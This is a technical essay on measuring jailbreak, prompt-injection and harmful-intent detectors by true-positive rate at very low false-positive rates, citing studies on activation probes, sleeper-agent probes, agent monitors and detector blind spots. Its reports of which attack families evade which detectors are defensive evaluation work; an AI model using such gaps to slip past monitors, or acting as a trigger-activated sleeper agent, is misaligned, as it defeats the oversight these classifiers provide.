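*Lognormal Lorenz and normal receiver operating characteristic curves as mirror images* calls this perhaps the most common model of the ROC curve. It gives the following values:

| d | AUROC | TPR at FPR 5% | At 1% | At 0.1% | At 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.71 | 20% | 6% | 1% | 0.2% |
| 2 | 0.92 | 64% | 37% | 14% | 4% |
| 3 | 0.983 | 91% | 75% | 46% | 24% |
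| 4 | 0.998 | 99% | 95% | 82% | 61% |

At an FPR of 0.1%, this classifier misses six of every seven harmful prompts, even though its AUROC of 0.92 looks good in a results table. Small differences in AUROC matter a great deal near the top of the scale. From d = 3 to d = 4, the AUROC rises by only 0.015, while the TPR at an FPR of 0.1% rises from 46% to 82%.

The classifier from the earlier examples, with a TPR of 90% at an FPR of 1%, would have a d of 3.6 and an AUROC of 0.9946. With one harmful prompt in 10,000, about 99% of its flags would be wrong. Lowering the FPR to 0.01% at the same TPR would make about half of its flags correct, which would take a d of 5.0 and an AUROC of 0.9998. In a paper that rounds to two decimals, this improvement would appear as a change in AUROC from 0.99 to 1.00.

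### Effect sizes and p-values

The psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed calling an effect size of 0.8 "large". His convention suits research on whether two groups differ on average. A detector with d = 0.8 and normally distributed scores catches about 6% of harmful items at an FPR of 1%. On the example traffic, it would catch about 6 of the 100 harmful prompts a day and raise 9,999 false flags.

Geneticists had the same difficulty with odds ratios, which measure how strongly a gene variant is associated with a disease. *Interpretation of Genetic Association Studies* calculates how many healthy people a test would mislabel if it used a single variant to detect 80% of patients. With an odds ratio of 1.5 it would mislabel about 73% of them, with 10 about 29%, and with 50, which is higher than almost any such study finds, still 7%. A classifier with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 1% has an odds ratio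 of 891:

(0.90 / 0.10) / (0.01 / 0.99) = 891

A p-value is weaker evidence still, because it also depends on the size of the sample. In a t-test that compares the mean scores of n harmful and n harmless items, the test statistic is roughly

t ≈ d × √(n / 2)

so any difference, however small, becomes significant if n is large enough. Yoo and Ioannidis (2026), in *Addressing threats to validity in large dataset research*, show this with simulated groups whose true effect size is always 0.15. They ran 300 tests at each of several total sample sizes between 100 and 9,000, and the p-values fell steadily as the samples grew. By the formula, a typical p-value is about 0.45 with 50 items in each group and about 10⁻¹² with 4,500. The usefulness of the score is the same in both cases. With d = 0.15 the AUROC is 0.54, and at an FPR of 1% the TPR is 1.5%, hardly better than flagging prompts at random.

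### Equal AUROC, unequal detection

The table above holds only if the harmful and harmless scores are equally spread out. If the harmful scores have mean μ and standard deviation σ, and the harmless ones still have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the formulas become

AUROC = Φ(μ / √(1 + σ²))

TPR at FPR α = Φ((μ − z) / σ)

Psychologists use the first formula to compare observers in detection experiments, as *Parsimonious estimation of signal detection models from confidence ratings* describes. The second is the standard "binormal" curve for medical tests. The next table varies the spread of the harmful scores and adjusts their mean to keep the AUROC at 0.92.

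| σ of harmful scores | μ | AUROC | TPR at FPR 0.1% | At 1% | At 5% | At 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.58 | 0.92 | 0.1% | 7% | 45% | 99.9% |
| 1 | 2.00 | 0.92 | 14% | 37% | 64% | 98% |
| 2 | 3.16 | 0.92 | 51% | 66% | 78% | 94% |

At an FPR of 0.1%, the classifier with widely spread harmful scores catches about 400 times as many harmful prompts as the one with tightly bunched scores. At high FPRs it catches slightly fewer, and the two differences cancel out in the AUROC. Cohen's d doesn't distinguish the classifiers either, because it is exactly 2 in all three rows if the standard deviation is pooled over the two classes. *Ready to ROC?*, a tutorial on ROC analysis, treats the AUROC as an effect size, and under this model the AUROC and d can each be calculated from the other.

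The difference comes from how widely the harmful prompts' scores are spread. If the spread is wide, some harmful prompts are blatant and score far above any harmless prompt, so a strict threshold still catches them. If all harmful prompts score about the same, the threshold catches either nearly all of them or nearly none. For example, when every harmful prompt has exactly the same score and 8% of harmless prompts score higher, the AUROC is 0.92, but the TPR is zero at every FPR below 8% and 100% above it.

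Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, found that a jailbreak detector with a high AUROC for one family of attacks missed nearly all of them at a low FPR. They tested four detectors that read a language model's internal signals, and a simpler one that measures how unusual the text is, on four models and twelve families of published jailbreaks. One of the detectors, MTK, compares a prompt's activations with those of 1,600 reference prompts. On Llama-3, its AUROC was 0.918 for a family of attacks that append a suffix to the request. With the threshold set for an FPR of 5% (3.2% on the test prompts), it caught 0.2% of these attacks. If the scores for attacks and harmless prompts had been normally distributed with equal spread, the same AUROC would have given a TPR of about 55% at an FPR of 3.2%.

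On Llama-2, the TPR for this family rose from 11.4% at an FPR of 5.4% to 100% at an FPR of 7.6%. The 500 prompts all contained the same underlying request, which might explain why their scores were so close together. Tehabsim and colleagues also built 850 prompts of the same type with different requests, and MTK still caught only 0.7% of them on Llama-3 and 11.2% on Llama-2.

Choosing a detector by AUROC could also mean choosing the wrong one. Averaged over the twelve families on Llama-3, MTK had the highest AUROC in the study (0.962), but its TPR was 17.4% with the threshold set for an FPR of 1%. A linear probe on the same model had a lower AUROC (0.938) but a TPR of 41.6%, the highest of any internal detector at that setting.

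### Activation probes on twelve models

*Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (Llorente-Saguer, 2026) compared AUROC and TPR at an FPR of 1% on a larger set of twelve small language models, with 0.5 to 1.3 billion parameters, from the Qwen2.5, Qwen3.5, Llama-3.2 and Gemma-3 families. The models from each family were a base model, a version trained to follow instructions and an "abliterated" version, from which other developers had removed the tendency to refuse.

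Each probe finds a direction in the model's activations that separates harmful from harmless prompts and scores new prompts along it. Llorente-Saguer fitted the probes on 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts, used another 50 of each to choose which layer to read, and tested on 670 harmful and 750 harmless prompts. The harmless test prompts were 500 ordinary instructions from the Alpaca data set and 250 hard negatives from XSTest. The study compared three supervised ways of finding the direction and ran four existing safety classifiers on the same prompts.

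The table sets the measured TPR beside the value that the equal-variance normal model would predict from the AUROC alone.

| Classifier | AUROC | TPR at FPR 1%, predicted from AUROC | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe optimised for ranking (mean of 12 models) | 0.982 | 74% | 80% |
| Probe from the difference of class means (mean of 12) | 0.975 | 67% | 71% |
| Probe that measures angles (mean of 12) | 0.962 | 57% | 61% |
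| WildGuard, 7 billion parameters | 0.998 | 96% | 99.6% |
| Llama Guard 3, 8 billion | 0.994 | 89% | 93% |
| Latent Guard, a probe | 0.959 | 55% | 58% |
| ShieldGemma, 9 billion | 0.939 | 44% | 30% |

Llorente-Saguer stresses that all three types of probe have a mean AUROC above 0.96 and so look interchangeable, while their TPRs range from 61% to 80%. On single models the ranges are wider, with AUROCs from 0.90 to 0.99 and TPRs from 36% to 89%. Much of this contrast seems to be a matter of scale, since the measured TPR is within about six percentage points of the value in the predicted column for six of the seven classifiers. The differences also appear in the AUROCs, but in the second and third decimals, where few readers look for them.

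ShieldGemma, a safety classifier from Google, is the exception. It missed about 70% of the harmful prompts, and its TPR was 14 points lower than expected from its AUROC. Against the ordinary Alpaca instructions, its AUROC was about 0.99 and its TPR between 80% and 95%, depending on the source of the harmful prompts. Against the XSTest prompts, its AUROC was between 0.76 and 0.86 and its TPR between 15% and 31%. The overall AUROC of 0.939 averages over both kinds of harmless prompt, but the threshold used for the TPR depends on the highest harmless scores. Nearly all of those scores probably came from the XSTest prompts, which are hard negatives and made up a third of the harmless prompts.

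The 1% figures are based on few harmless prompts. One percent of 750 is 7.5, so the threshold lies between the seventh- and eighth-highest harmless scores, and for the results against XSTest alone it depends on two or three prompts. The uncertainty is therefore large. For the best type of probe on the abliterated Qwen2.5 model, the TPR was 72%, with a 95% confidence interval from 46% to 84%. The averages over twelve models are steadier, but every model saw the same 750 harmless prompts, so a few unusual ones could shift all the results together. The study doesn't report results at an FPR of 0.1%, which would correspond to less than one harmless prompt.

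Llorente-Saguer found a larger difference when applying the probe direction from one version of a model to another, as an operator would by updating a model but keeping the old probe. This had little effect in three of the four families. In Gemma-3, applying the base model's direction to the instruction-following version lowered the AUROC from 0.979 to 0.922, but it lowered the TPR at an FPR of 1% from 75% to 17.5%.

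### What AUROC is good for

Llorente-Saguer asked whether a model still registers that a request is harmful after someone has removed its refusals. For the best type of probe, the AUROC on each abliterated model was within 0.007 of that on the instruction-following original, so the signal had clearly survived. The TPRs are less conclusive. On Qwen2.5 the TPR fell from 83% to 72%, but the confidence intervals overlap so much that the fall may be noise.

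AUROC is steadier than the TPR at a low FPR because it uses every pair of one harmful and one harmless prompt, about 500,000 pairs in this study, while the TPR depends on the scores of a handful of harmless prompts. But comparing the widths of their confidence intervals overstates this advantage. For the abliterated Qwen2.5 model, the interval is 0.975 to 0.986 for the AUROC and 46% to 84% for the TPR, which is about 35 times as wide. Under the normal model, the AUROC interval corresponds to TPRs between 67% and 78%, which is still much more precise than the TPR's own interval. This conversion is only valid if the scores follow the normal model, and ShieldGemma's did not.

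AUROC also needs no threshold. This helps researchers compare ways of reading a signal from a model, because they can't know which FPR a future operator will accept, and two detectors may use quite different score scales. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) recommends AUROC when a fixed number of items will get a positive label and the threshold is uncertain, as with a team of moderators who can read only a limited number of comments a day and whose hours may change. For a filter that decides on each prompt separately at a known threshold, the paper recommends net benefit, which weighs the benefit of correct flags against the harm of false ones.

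The base rate doesn't affect AUROC either, as Austin and Steyerberg confirm for their normal model. This is an advantage over precision and AUPRC, but the TPR at a fixed FPR shares it. And AUROC does depend on how varied the test items are. Austin and Steyerberg show that if a one-unit rise in some measure always increases the log-odds of the outcome by β, and the measure has a standard deviation of σ in each class, then

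AUROC = Φ(σβ / √2)

With β = 1, the AUROC is 0.76 if σ is 1 and 0.92 if σ is 2. Testing a classifier on small talk and blatant attacks, with little in between, can therefore raise its AUROC without any change in the classifier.

AUROC, reported with a TPR, helps explain why a detector fails. Tehabsim and colleagues distinguish detectors that rank an attack family badly from those that rank it well but score it just below the threshold. HiddenDetect had an AUROC of 0.09 for the suffix attacks on Llama-3, meaning these attacks usually scored lower than harmless prompts. No reasonable threshold would fix that, so the detector needs a different score. By contrast, MTK on Llama-2 would catch the whole family if the operator could accept an FPR of 7.6%.

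AUROC is therefore a sensible main metric for a research claim that a signal exists, as long as the two classes differ only in harm. In Llorente-Saguer's data, even a randomly chosen direction in the activations gave an AUROC between 0.54 and 0.74 when whichever end of the direction worked better was counted as harmful. The top of that range is higher than the AUROC implied by a "large" effect size of 0.8. The harmful and harmless prompts came from different data sets, so they could also differ in wording and format. Before Llorente-Saguer removed the closing punctuation, a classifier that used only that punctuation could separate the main harmful set from Alpaca with an AUROC above 0.99.

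### A precedent from privacy research

Researchers who study privacy attacks have already moved away from average metrics. In a membership inference attack, someone with access to a trained model tries to determine whether a particular record was in its training data. If the training data came from one clinic's patients, correctly identifying a person's record as part of it reveals that the person was treated there. The attack is also a classifier, since it gives each record a score and labels the record a member if the score is above a threshold.

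Early papers judged membership inference attacks by accuracy, or by precision and recall on test sets with a far higher share of members than a real population would have. Rezaei and Liu (2020), in *On the Difficulty of Membership Inference Attacks*, objected that the attacks had high, unreported false-positive rates. Most records are not in any given training set, so an attacker would be wrong about most of the people the attack flagged.

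Carlini and colleagues illustrated the problem with two imaginary attacks. One identifies 0.1% of people with certainty and guesses at random for everyone else. The other is right 50.05% of the time for each person. Both have an accuracy of 50.05%, but only the first can expose anyone. The first attack's AUROC is also close to 0.5. Even when the only question is whether a signal exists, then, an AUROC near 0.5 doesn't rule out a signal that is perfect for a small group.

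They then tested published attacks on an image classifier trained on the CIFAR-10 data set:

| Attack | Accuracy on a balanced test set | TPR at FPR 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Yeom and colleagues | 59.4% | 0.0% |
| Long and colleagues | 53.5% | 2.2% |
| Carlini and colleagues | 63.8% | 8.4% |

The attack by Yeom and colleagues classifies a record as a member if the model's error on it is low. In this test it did no better than chance at any FPR below 20%. It was good at recognising non-members, which gave it respectable accuracy but is little use to an attacker. The attack by Long and colleagues was much less accurate overall, but it could identify some members with few false alarms. Carlini and colleagues recommended that papers report the TPR at a fixed low FPR, such as 0.1% or 0.001%, and plot the ROC curve on logarithmic axes, which give the low rates more room.

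*Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) described a "growing consensus" that average accuracy is not a meaningful metric for membership inference attacks. *Gaussian Membership Inference Privacy* (2023) repeated its main plots on logarithmic axes to show that its results also held at low false positive rates. Neither paper measured how widely this practice had spread, so they are only suggestive evidence that the norm had changed.

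Someone with a background in privacy research then proposed the same change for AI alignment, in a post called *PSA* on the online forum LessWrong. The post responds to Anthropic's *probes catch sleeper agents*, which tested linear probes on "sleeper agents", models that Anthropic had trained to misbehave when a certain trigger appears. The probes had AUROCs above 99%. Anthropic also enlarged the part of its ROC plots below an FPR of 5%, which let readers estimate the TPR at an FPR of 1% but not at 0.1%. *PSA* recommends that anyone presenting a classifier for misalignment report the TPR at FPRs of 0.1%, 1% and 5% and plot the ROC curve on logarithmic axes. Its main reason is that when every probe has an AUROC of about 99%, researchers can't show that a new one is better. A commenter welcomed the idea and posted the sleeper-agent plot on logarithmic axes, with a table of TPRs at the three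 suggested rates.

The analogy with privacy attacks has a limit. A membership attack succeeds if it exposes a few people with certainty, so a TPR of 8% at an FPR of 0.1% is alarming, but a jailbreak filter with those rates lets 92% of attacks through. Detecting a few cases with confidence is enough for a defender only in special situations, such as when one confirmed detection would lead a company to withdraw a model. *PSA* argues from the importance of rare events in both fields, but for safety classifiers the low base rate of harm is the better argument.

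Papers on safety classifiers have begun to follow the privacy researchers. Liu cites membership inference as a precedent for judging injection detectors by their TPR at an FPR of 1%, and Akinrele and Gowda report AUROC beside the TPR at FPRs of 1%, 5% and 10%. Other papers still emphasize AUROC. *Learning to Detect Unknown Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) presents AUROCs in its main text and leaves the TPR at an FPR of 1% to an appendix. At that FPR, most of the competing methods catch very few attacks, and often almost none. Tehabsim and colleagues and Llorente-Saguer also report no TPR at an FPR below 1%.

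## Measuring detection at very low false-positive rates

In the example traffic, where one prompt in 10,000 is harmful, a filter needs an FPR of about 0.01% for half of its flags to be correct. Measuring TPR at that FPR takes far more data than measuring it at 1% or 5%. The evaluator first chooses a target FPR and collects enough harmless items to measure it, then sets the threshold on data kept apart from the test set. Finally, the evaluator runs the classifier on the test set and reports the measured TPR and FPR at that threshold, both with confidence intervals.

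The target follows from the base rate and the cost of a flag, but it also needs a unit. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) describes an injection detector that reads a document in short windows and flags the document if any window scores above the threshold. A 2,000-word document has 402 windows. If false alarms were independent, an FPR of 1% per window would mean an FPR of 98% per document, and keeping the document rate at 1% would require a window rate of 0.0025%:

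1 − (1 − 0.01)^(1/402) = 0.000025

An easier method is to give each harmless document the score of its highest-scoring window and set the threshold on those scores. The target false-positive rate then stays at 1%, and the method doesn't require the windows to be independent.

### How many harmless items a claim needs

Suppose a classifier flags none of n harmless test items. If its true FPR is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the FPR is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

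(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

If a classifier flags none of n harmless items, the 95% upper confidence bound on its false-positive rate (FPR) is about 3/n, where 3 approximates −ln 0.05. With 250 items the bound is 1.2%, so even a perfect result can't support a claim that the FPR is below 1%. A claim of 0.1% needs about 3,000 items, and a claim of 0.01% needs about 30,000. These are minimum sizes because they assume no false positives. A classifier with a true FPR of 0.05% would flag at least one item in 78% of tests with 3,000 items, and those tests would fail to support the 0.1% claim even though it is true.

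Liu's tests of injection detectors show that finding no false positives in a small sample doesn't establish a very low false-positive rate. At its default threshold, a detector from Horizon-Labs flagged none of 339 harmless tool outputs from AgentDojo, which gives an upper confidence bound of 0.9% on its false-positive rate. The same detector flagged 0.7% of 1,533 harmless outputs from τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service. The two sets differ in format, so the comparison isn't exact, but the rate on τ-bench is below the upper bound from AgentDojo.

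When a test does produce false positives, the width of the interval depends mainly on how many there are. In each row of this table the measured FPR is 0.1%:

| Harmless items | False positives | 95% interval for the FPR |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.003% to 0.56% |
| 3,000 | 3 | 0.02% to 0.29% |
| 10,000 | 10 | 0.05% to 0.18% |
| 100,000 | 100 | 0.08% to 0.12% |

Even the third row leaves precision uncertain by a factor of about three. With a TPR of 90% and one harmful prompt in 10,000, precision is about 15% at an FPR of 0.05% and about 5% at an FPR of 0.18%.

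Estimating the TPR usually takes fewer items because it is rarely close to zero. With 1,000 independent harmful prompts, a TPR of 90% has an interval of about two percentage points either side. The interval can be much wider when a paper splits its attacks into families, because each family has fewer prompts. The smallest of the twelve jailbreak families that Tehabsim and colleagues tested has 19 prompts. At the 5% setting, MTK caught 14 of them on Llama-2, or 74%, with an interval from 51% to 88%.

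At low FPRs, a few harmful prompts mislabeled as harmless can spoil the measurement. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025), a benchmark for jailbreak detectors, took its harmless prompts from WildChat. It used a language model to answer each prompt, manually reviewed the 1,200 prompts that led to toxic answers, and found 54 jailbreaks. That left 19,650 harmless prompts, enough for about 20 false positives at an FPR of 0.1%. If the 54 jailbreaks had stayed in the harmless set, a classifier that caught all of them would have had a measured FPR of at least 0.27%, even if it never flagged a harmless prompt.

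### Near-duplicates

The 3/n rule assumes independent items. If a test set consists of groups of m similar items, and the outcomes of two items in the same group have a correlation of ρ, the effective sample size is roughly

effective n = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Suppose somebody writes 300 harmless prompts and has a language model produce ten versions of each. If all versions of a prompt always get the same verdict, ρ is 1 and the 3,000 items count as only 300 independent ones. A result with no false positives then gives an upper bound of 1% on the false-positive rate, instead of the 0.1% that 3,000 independent items would give. With ρ = 0.5, the effective size is 545 and the bound is 0.55%. Liu's 339 tool outputs came from 97 tasks, so in the worst case (ρ = 1) the bound for the Horizon-Labs detector is 3.1%.

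Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, applied this reasoning to probes that monitor AI agents. Agent benchmarks often run the same task several times and score many steps of each run, which produces thousands of rows from a few dozen tasks. Gao therefore counted each group of related runs once, using its highest harmless score. Counted this way, a benchmark of browser agents had only 23 independent harmless cases for setting the threshold, though it had plenty of rows. A threshold that keeps the FPR below 5% with 95% confidence needs at least 59 cases, and one for 10% needs 29. Gao therefore set no threshold and reported no TPR for that benchmark, although the probe had an AUROC of 0.874.

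Removing near-duplicates before the test avoids the problem. If they are worth keeping, the evaluator can calculate confidence intervals by resampling whole groups of near-duplicates, as Gao did.

### Fixing the threshold in advance

Many papers choose the threshold on the test set itself. An evaluator might sort the scores of 1,000 harmless test prompts and set the threshold at the second-highest, so that exactly one prompt exceeds it. The measured FPR is 0.1% by construction. But a new harmless prompt from the same source is equally likely to land in any of the 1,001 places in the ranking, and two of those places are above the threshold, so the true FPR is 0.2% on average. With 10,000 prompts, ten of them above the threshold, the average is 0.11%, so a larger test set makes the error smaller. The reported TPR is also too high, because a threshold with a true FPR of 0.1% would usually have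 to be stricter.

Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, simulated the usual practice of choosing the lowest threshold whose measured false-positive rate (FPR) is within a target, here 5%. They did this on 1,000 simulated data sets of 1,000 items each, with half the items negative on average. Only about half of the chosen thresholds had a true FPR below 5%, and cross-validation did no better.

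Their solution uses a separate set of n harmless items, the calibration set, which must play no part in training the classifier. For a target FPR of α, the evaluator takes the lowest threshold with at most k calibration items above it, where k is the largest number that satisfies

P(Binomial(n, α) ≤ k) ≤ 5%

The true FPR then exceeds α in at most 5% of calibration sets, whatever the score distribution. The rule gives these results for a target of 0.1%. The last column assumes normal scores with equal spread and an effect size of 4.

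| Harmless calibration items | Most that may score above the threshold | Average true FPR | TPR at that FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,995 | 0 | 0.03% | 73% |
| 10,000 | 4 | 0.05% | 76% |
| 100,000 | 83 | 0.08% | 80% |
| No limit | | 0.1% | 82% |

With fewer than 2,995 items, no threshold meets the condition. The safety margin lowers TPR by nine points with 2,995 items and by two points with 100,000. An operator who only needs the FPR to be close to the target could use a simpler rule, but a paper that guarantees a maximum FPR should use this rule or an equivalent one.

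*PVDetector* (2026), a paper on an injection detector, separated the two sets but used only 100 harmless queries to set a threshold for an FPR of at most 1%. If one of the 100 queries exceeds the threshold, the 95% upper bound on the true FPR is 4.7%. By the rule above, a target of 1% needs at least 299 harmless queries.

A threshold chosen on the test set can still support a negative conclusion. Liu set each detector's threshold on the test's own harmless items and notes that this favours the detectors. Even so, PIGuard caught only 2.1% of one set of AgentDojo injections at an FPR of 1%, and a threshold fixed in advance would be unlikely to have done much better. *PIDS-Bench* makes the same argument about one detector. A search directly on the hard negatives found no threshold at which the detector's FPR on them fell to 5% and it still caught at least half of the attacks.

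### Reporting the rate that the threshold achieved

Once the threshold is fixed, the FPR measured on the test set will differ from the target. Tehabsim and colleagues calibrated thresholds for an FPR of 1% on about 1,000 prompts from real users and tested them on 500 others from the same collection. Across their detectors and models, the achieved FPR ranged from 0.4% to 2.0%, or 2 to 10 of the 500 test prompts.

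Differences between nominal and achieved FPR can distort a comparison. On the model Vicuna, MTK had a mean TPR of 36.9% over the twelve families and HiddenDetect 26.8%, both at a nominal FPR of 1%. But the achieved FPR was 2.0% for MTK and 0.6% for HiddenDetect. Some or all of MTK's lead may come from its looser threshold, which readers could not see in a table with only the nominal rate.

The achieved FPR can also be too high for chance to explain. In Gao's test on AgentDojo, the threshold for an FPR of 10% was set using 100 independent harmless cases, and the rule allowed four of them to exceed it. On the test set, 14 of 75 cases (18.7%) exceeded it. Gao calculated a 0.17% probability of a result this high if the calibration and test cases came from the same distribution. The two sets evidently came from different distributions, which is a common reason for thresholds to fail on new data.

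A confidence interval for the TPR should include sampling error from both the harmful test prompts and the harmless prompts used to set the threshold. Resampling both sets and recalculating the threshold each time accounts for both. An interval that treats the threshold as fixed describes performance at that threshold, which is useful to an operator who has already chosen it, but the interval is too narrow for comparing two methods.

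### PromptShield

Jacob and colleagues built PromptShield, a benchmark and a detector, because they thought existing injection detectors raised too many false alarms for real use. The benchmark's conversational data consists of ordinary chatbot requests, all harmless in this setting because users have no reason to inject instructions into their own chats. Its application data combines a developer's instruction with a text to process, and only this data contains injections. A model provider that screens all its traffic has to handle both kinds, while a single application may receive only application data.

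The benchmark draws its training and evaluation data from different public data sets. The harmless evaluation data comes from real chatbot conversations, instructions written by people and programming tasks. Some attacks use templates from earlier research, and the training data also includes entries from a public hacking competition. The researchers trained their detector on 20,000 items, about half of them injections, and tested it on about 24,000.

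| Detector | AUROC | TPR at FPR 1% | At 0.5% | At 0.1% | At 0.05% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PromptShield, 8 billion parameters | 0.998 | 94.8% | 87.8% | 65.3% | 47.5% |
| PromptShield, 184 million | 0.976 | 43.2% | 40.5% | 31.5% | 0% |
| PromptGuard (Meta) | 0.874 | 12.8% | 12.4% | 9.4% | 1.5% |
| InjecGuard | 0.765 | 20.4% | 16.3% | 6.6% | 4.3% |
| Fmops | 0.754 | 13.0% | 8.4% | 2.1% | 1.5% |
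| ProtectAI v2 | 0.705 | 2.0% | 1.3% | 0% | 0% |

At an FPR of 0.1%, the larger PromptShield detector caught 65% of the injections, and the best earlier detector caught 9%. From the larger PromptShield's AUROC, the normal model predicts a TPR of 96% at an FPR of 1%, which is close to the measured value. At 0.1% it predicts 84%, far above the measured 65%, so extrapolating from the result at 1% would have overestimated detection. Even 65% is modest when attacks are rare, because with one injection in 10,000 items, about 6% of the flags would be correct.

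The smaller PromptShield drops from 31.5% to zero between the last two columns because no threshold below the maximum score of 1.0 brought its FPR down to 0.05%. Some harmless items probably received the maximum score. PromptGuard had a milder form of this problem, needing a threshold of 0.99988 to reach an FPR of 1%. Software that rounds scores to two or three decimals can make such a threshold unusable.

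The gap between 65% and 9% overstates the advantage somewhat. PromptShield was trained on the benchmark's training split, which shares some attack strategies with the evaluation split, and the other detectors were not. The larger PromptShield model is also about thirty times the size of PromptGuard. The fairest comparison is with the smaller PromptShield model, which is still far ahead at 31.5%. PromptGuard's figure also depends on which of its output labels is counted as a detection. The researchers used "jailbreak" because PromptGuard's developers told them it was closest to what the researchers meant by an injection.

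Jacob and colleagues set all the thresholds on the evaluation data, accepting any FPR within 25% of the target. They write that they should have used their validation data and recommend that others do so. But their validation set had only about 1,000 items, of which presumably about half were harmless. 500 harmless items are too few to set a threshold at 0.1%, so they would have needed a separate calibration set at least six times as large. Because the evaluation set was large, the bias from choosing thresholds on it is probably small compared with the gap between the detectors.

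The results at an FPR of 0.05% are much less certain. If half of the 24,000 evaluation items were harmless, that rate corresponds to six false positives, and the interval runs from 0.02% to 0.11%. The researchers also trained the large model on smaller samples. As the number of training items increased from 5,000 to 20,000, the AUROC rose from 0.991 to 0.998 and the TPR at 1% FPR rose from 89.6% to 94.8%, but the TPR at 0.05% FPR fell from 50.7% to 47.5%. The fall may well be noise, since the researchers report that results at extremely low FPRs varied with the random choice of validation items.

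### Injection detectors since PromptShield

Few published results for later injection detectors include an FPR of 0.1%, so it is hard to tell whether the field has improved on 65%. Liu's comparison of fifteen detectors, including several from 2026, reports TPRs only down to an FPR of 1%. On one of its AgentDojo test sets, the TPRs at that rate range from 0.5% to 82.2%. That set has 585 harmless outputs, so an FPR of 0.1% would mean less than one false positive. The 82.2% can't be compared with PromptShield's 94.8% because Liu's comparison uses different data and doesn't include PromptShield.

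Other papers fix the FPR at a higher value or don't fix it at all. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* gives the TPR at an FPR of 5% when it reports a single number, and recommends naming the data used for calibration. *PIShield* (2025) uses a default threshold of 0.5 and shows how the errors change as the threshold moves. *AlignSentinel* (2026) reports error rates to two decimals. Many of its FPRs are 0.00, which can mean anything below 0.5% even before sampling error. Detectors with true FPRs of 0.4% and 0.004% would look the same, although the first would raise a hundred times as many false alarms.

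### Log-space AUROC

The TPR at one low FPR is too unsteady to be a good way to compare many similar classifiers. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues (2025) had this problem in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, a study at Anthropic that compared low-compute methods for detecting requests about biological weapons: linear probes, models with a few retrained layers and separate classifiers of several sizes. They considered ordinary AUROC unreliable at low FPRs and the TPR at a single FPR "too noisy", so they measured the area under the ROC curve for FPRs from 0.001 to 0.1, with the FPR on a logarithmic scale.

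*How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?* (2026) uses the same range and scales the area so that it lies between 0 and 1. With a = 0.001 and b = 0.1, this gives

log-space AUROC = (1 / ln(b/a)) × ∫ TPR(f) / f df, for f from a to b

The result is an average TPR that gives equal weight to each tenfold range of FPR. Half the weight goes to FPRs from 0.1% to 1%, and half to FPRs from 1% to 10%. Ordinary AUROC gives the 0.1% to 1% range less than 1% of the weight. A perfect classifier scores 1 on both measures, but random scores give about 0.02 in log space, compared with 0.5 for ordinary AUROC.

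The next table shows both measures for normally distributed scores. The first three rows are the classifiers from the previous section that share an AUROC of 0.92 but differ in the spread σ of their scores on harmful inputs.

| Classifier | AUROC | TPR at FPR 0.1% | At 1% | Log-space AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.5 | 0.92 | 0.1% | 7% | 0.17 |
| σ = 1, d = 2 | 0.92 | 14% | 37% | 0.40 |
| σ = 2 | 0.92 | 51% | 66% | 0.66 |
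| σ = 1, d = 3 | 0.983 | 46% | 75% | 0.74 |
| σ = 1, d = 4 | 0.998 | 82% | 95% | 0.94 |

Log-space AUROC distinguishes the three classifiers that have the same standard AUROC, and it spreads out the scores of strong classifiers. It is less noisy than the TPR at a single false-positive rate because it averages over many thresholds. With 10,000 harmless prompts and d = 3, chance variation among those prompts produces a standard deviation of about 0.04 in the TPR at a 0.1% false-positive rate and about 0.01 in log-space AUROC.

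In the study, a classifier with one retrained layer did slightly better on this measure than a separate classifier that added about 25% to the compute. The better linear probes, which add almost no compute, ranked between separate classifiers that add about 2% and 9%. The researchers ran no adaptive attacks. They averaged the scores over three training runs with the data in different orders, and could not distinguish the effect of retraining 2, 4, 8 or 16 layers instead of one from the variation between runs. A larger test set would not have removed that variation, since it comes from training.

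The harmless test prompts included many hard negatives, so the researchers expected a much higher FPR on them than on ordinary traffic. About 4,000 of the 6,500 harmful prompts were transformed versions of a fixed set of questions, so the effective sample size is probably smaller than 6,500.

*Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) uses the measure over the same range and for the same reason. A shared range matters because a log-space AUROC from 0.01% to 1% would be lower for the same classifier. However, the range may be too high for some filters. Anthropic's newer jailbreak filter flagged 0.05% of production queries, which is below the range's lower end.

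### One point, several points, a curve or an area

The log-space AUROC can't replace a TPR at a stated threshold. Suppose one classifier catches nothing below an FPR of 1% and everything above it, while another catches half of the attacks at every FPR. Both have a log-space AUROC of 0.5 over the range from 0.1% to 10%. An operator who can accept an FPR of only 0.1% should choose the second, and one who can accept 2% should choose the first. The measure is most useful during development, when researchers compare dozens of variants and don't yet know the final threshold.

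A single TPR at the intended FPR is the most direct evidence for a deployment claim, provided the test has enough harmless items, but it can mislead readers who would tolerate a different FPR. Jacob and colleagues also trained PromptShield on three sizes of the FLAN-T5 model. At an FPR of 1%, the middle size (223 million parameters) caught 70.7% of the injections and the largest (751 million) caught 55.6%. At 0.1%, the largest caught more, 40.6% compared with 34.7% for the middle size. Reporting TPRs at several FPRs, such as 1%, 0.1% and 0.01%, reveals such reversals and lets readers use the FPR closest to their own. These TPRs aren't independent, since the same few high-scoring harmless items affect all of them.

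A partial area under the ROC curve is a compromise, but on a linear axis it is dominated by the upper end of its FPR range. *PIDS-Bench* measured the area below an FPR of 10%, and two of its detectors ranked in the opposite order from their full-AUROC ranking. Nine-tenths of that range lies above an FPR of 1%, so the reversal is little evidence of how the detectors compare at 0.1%.

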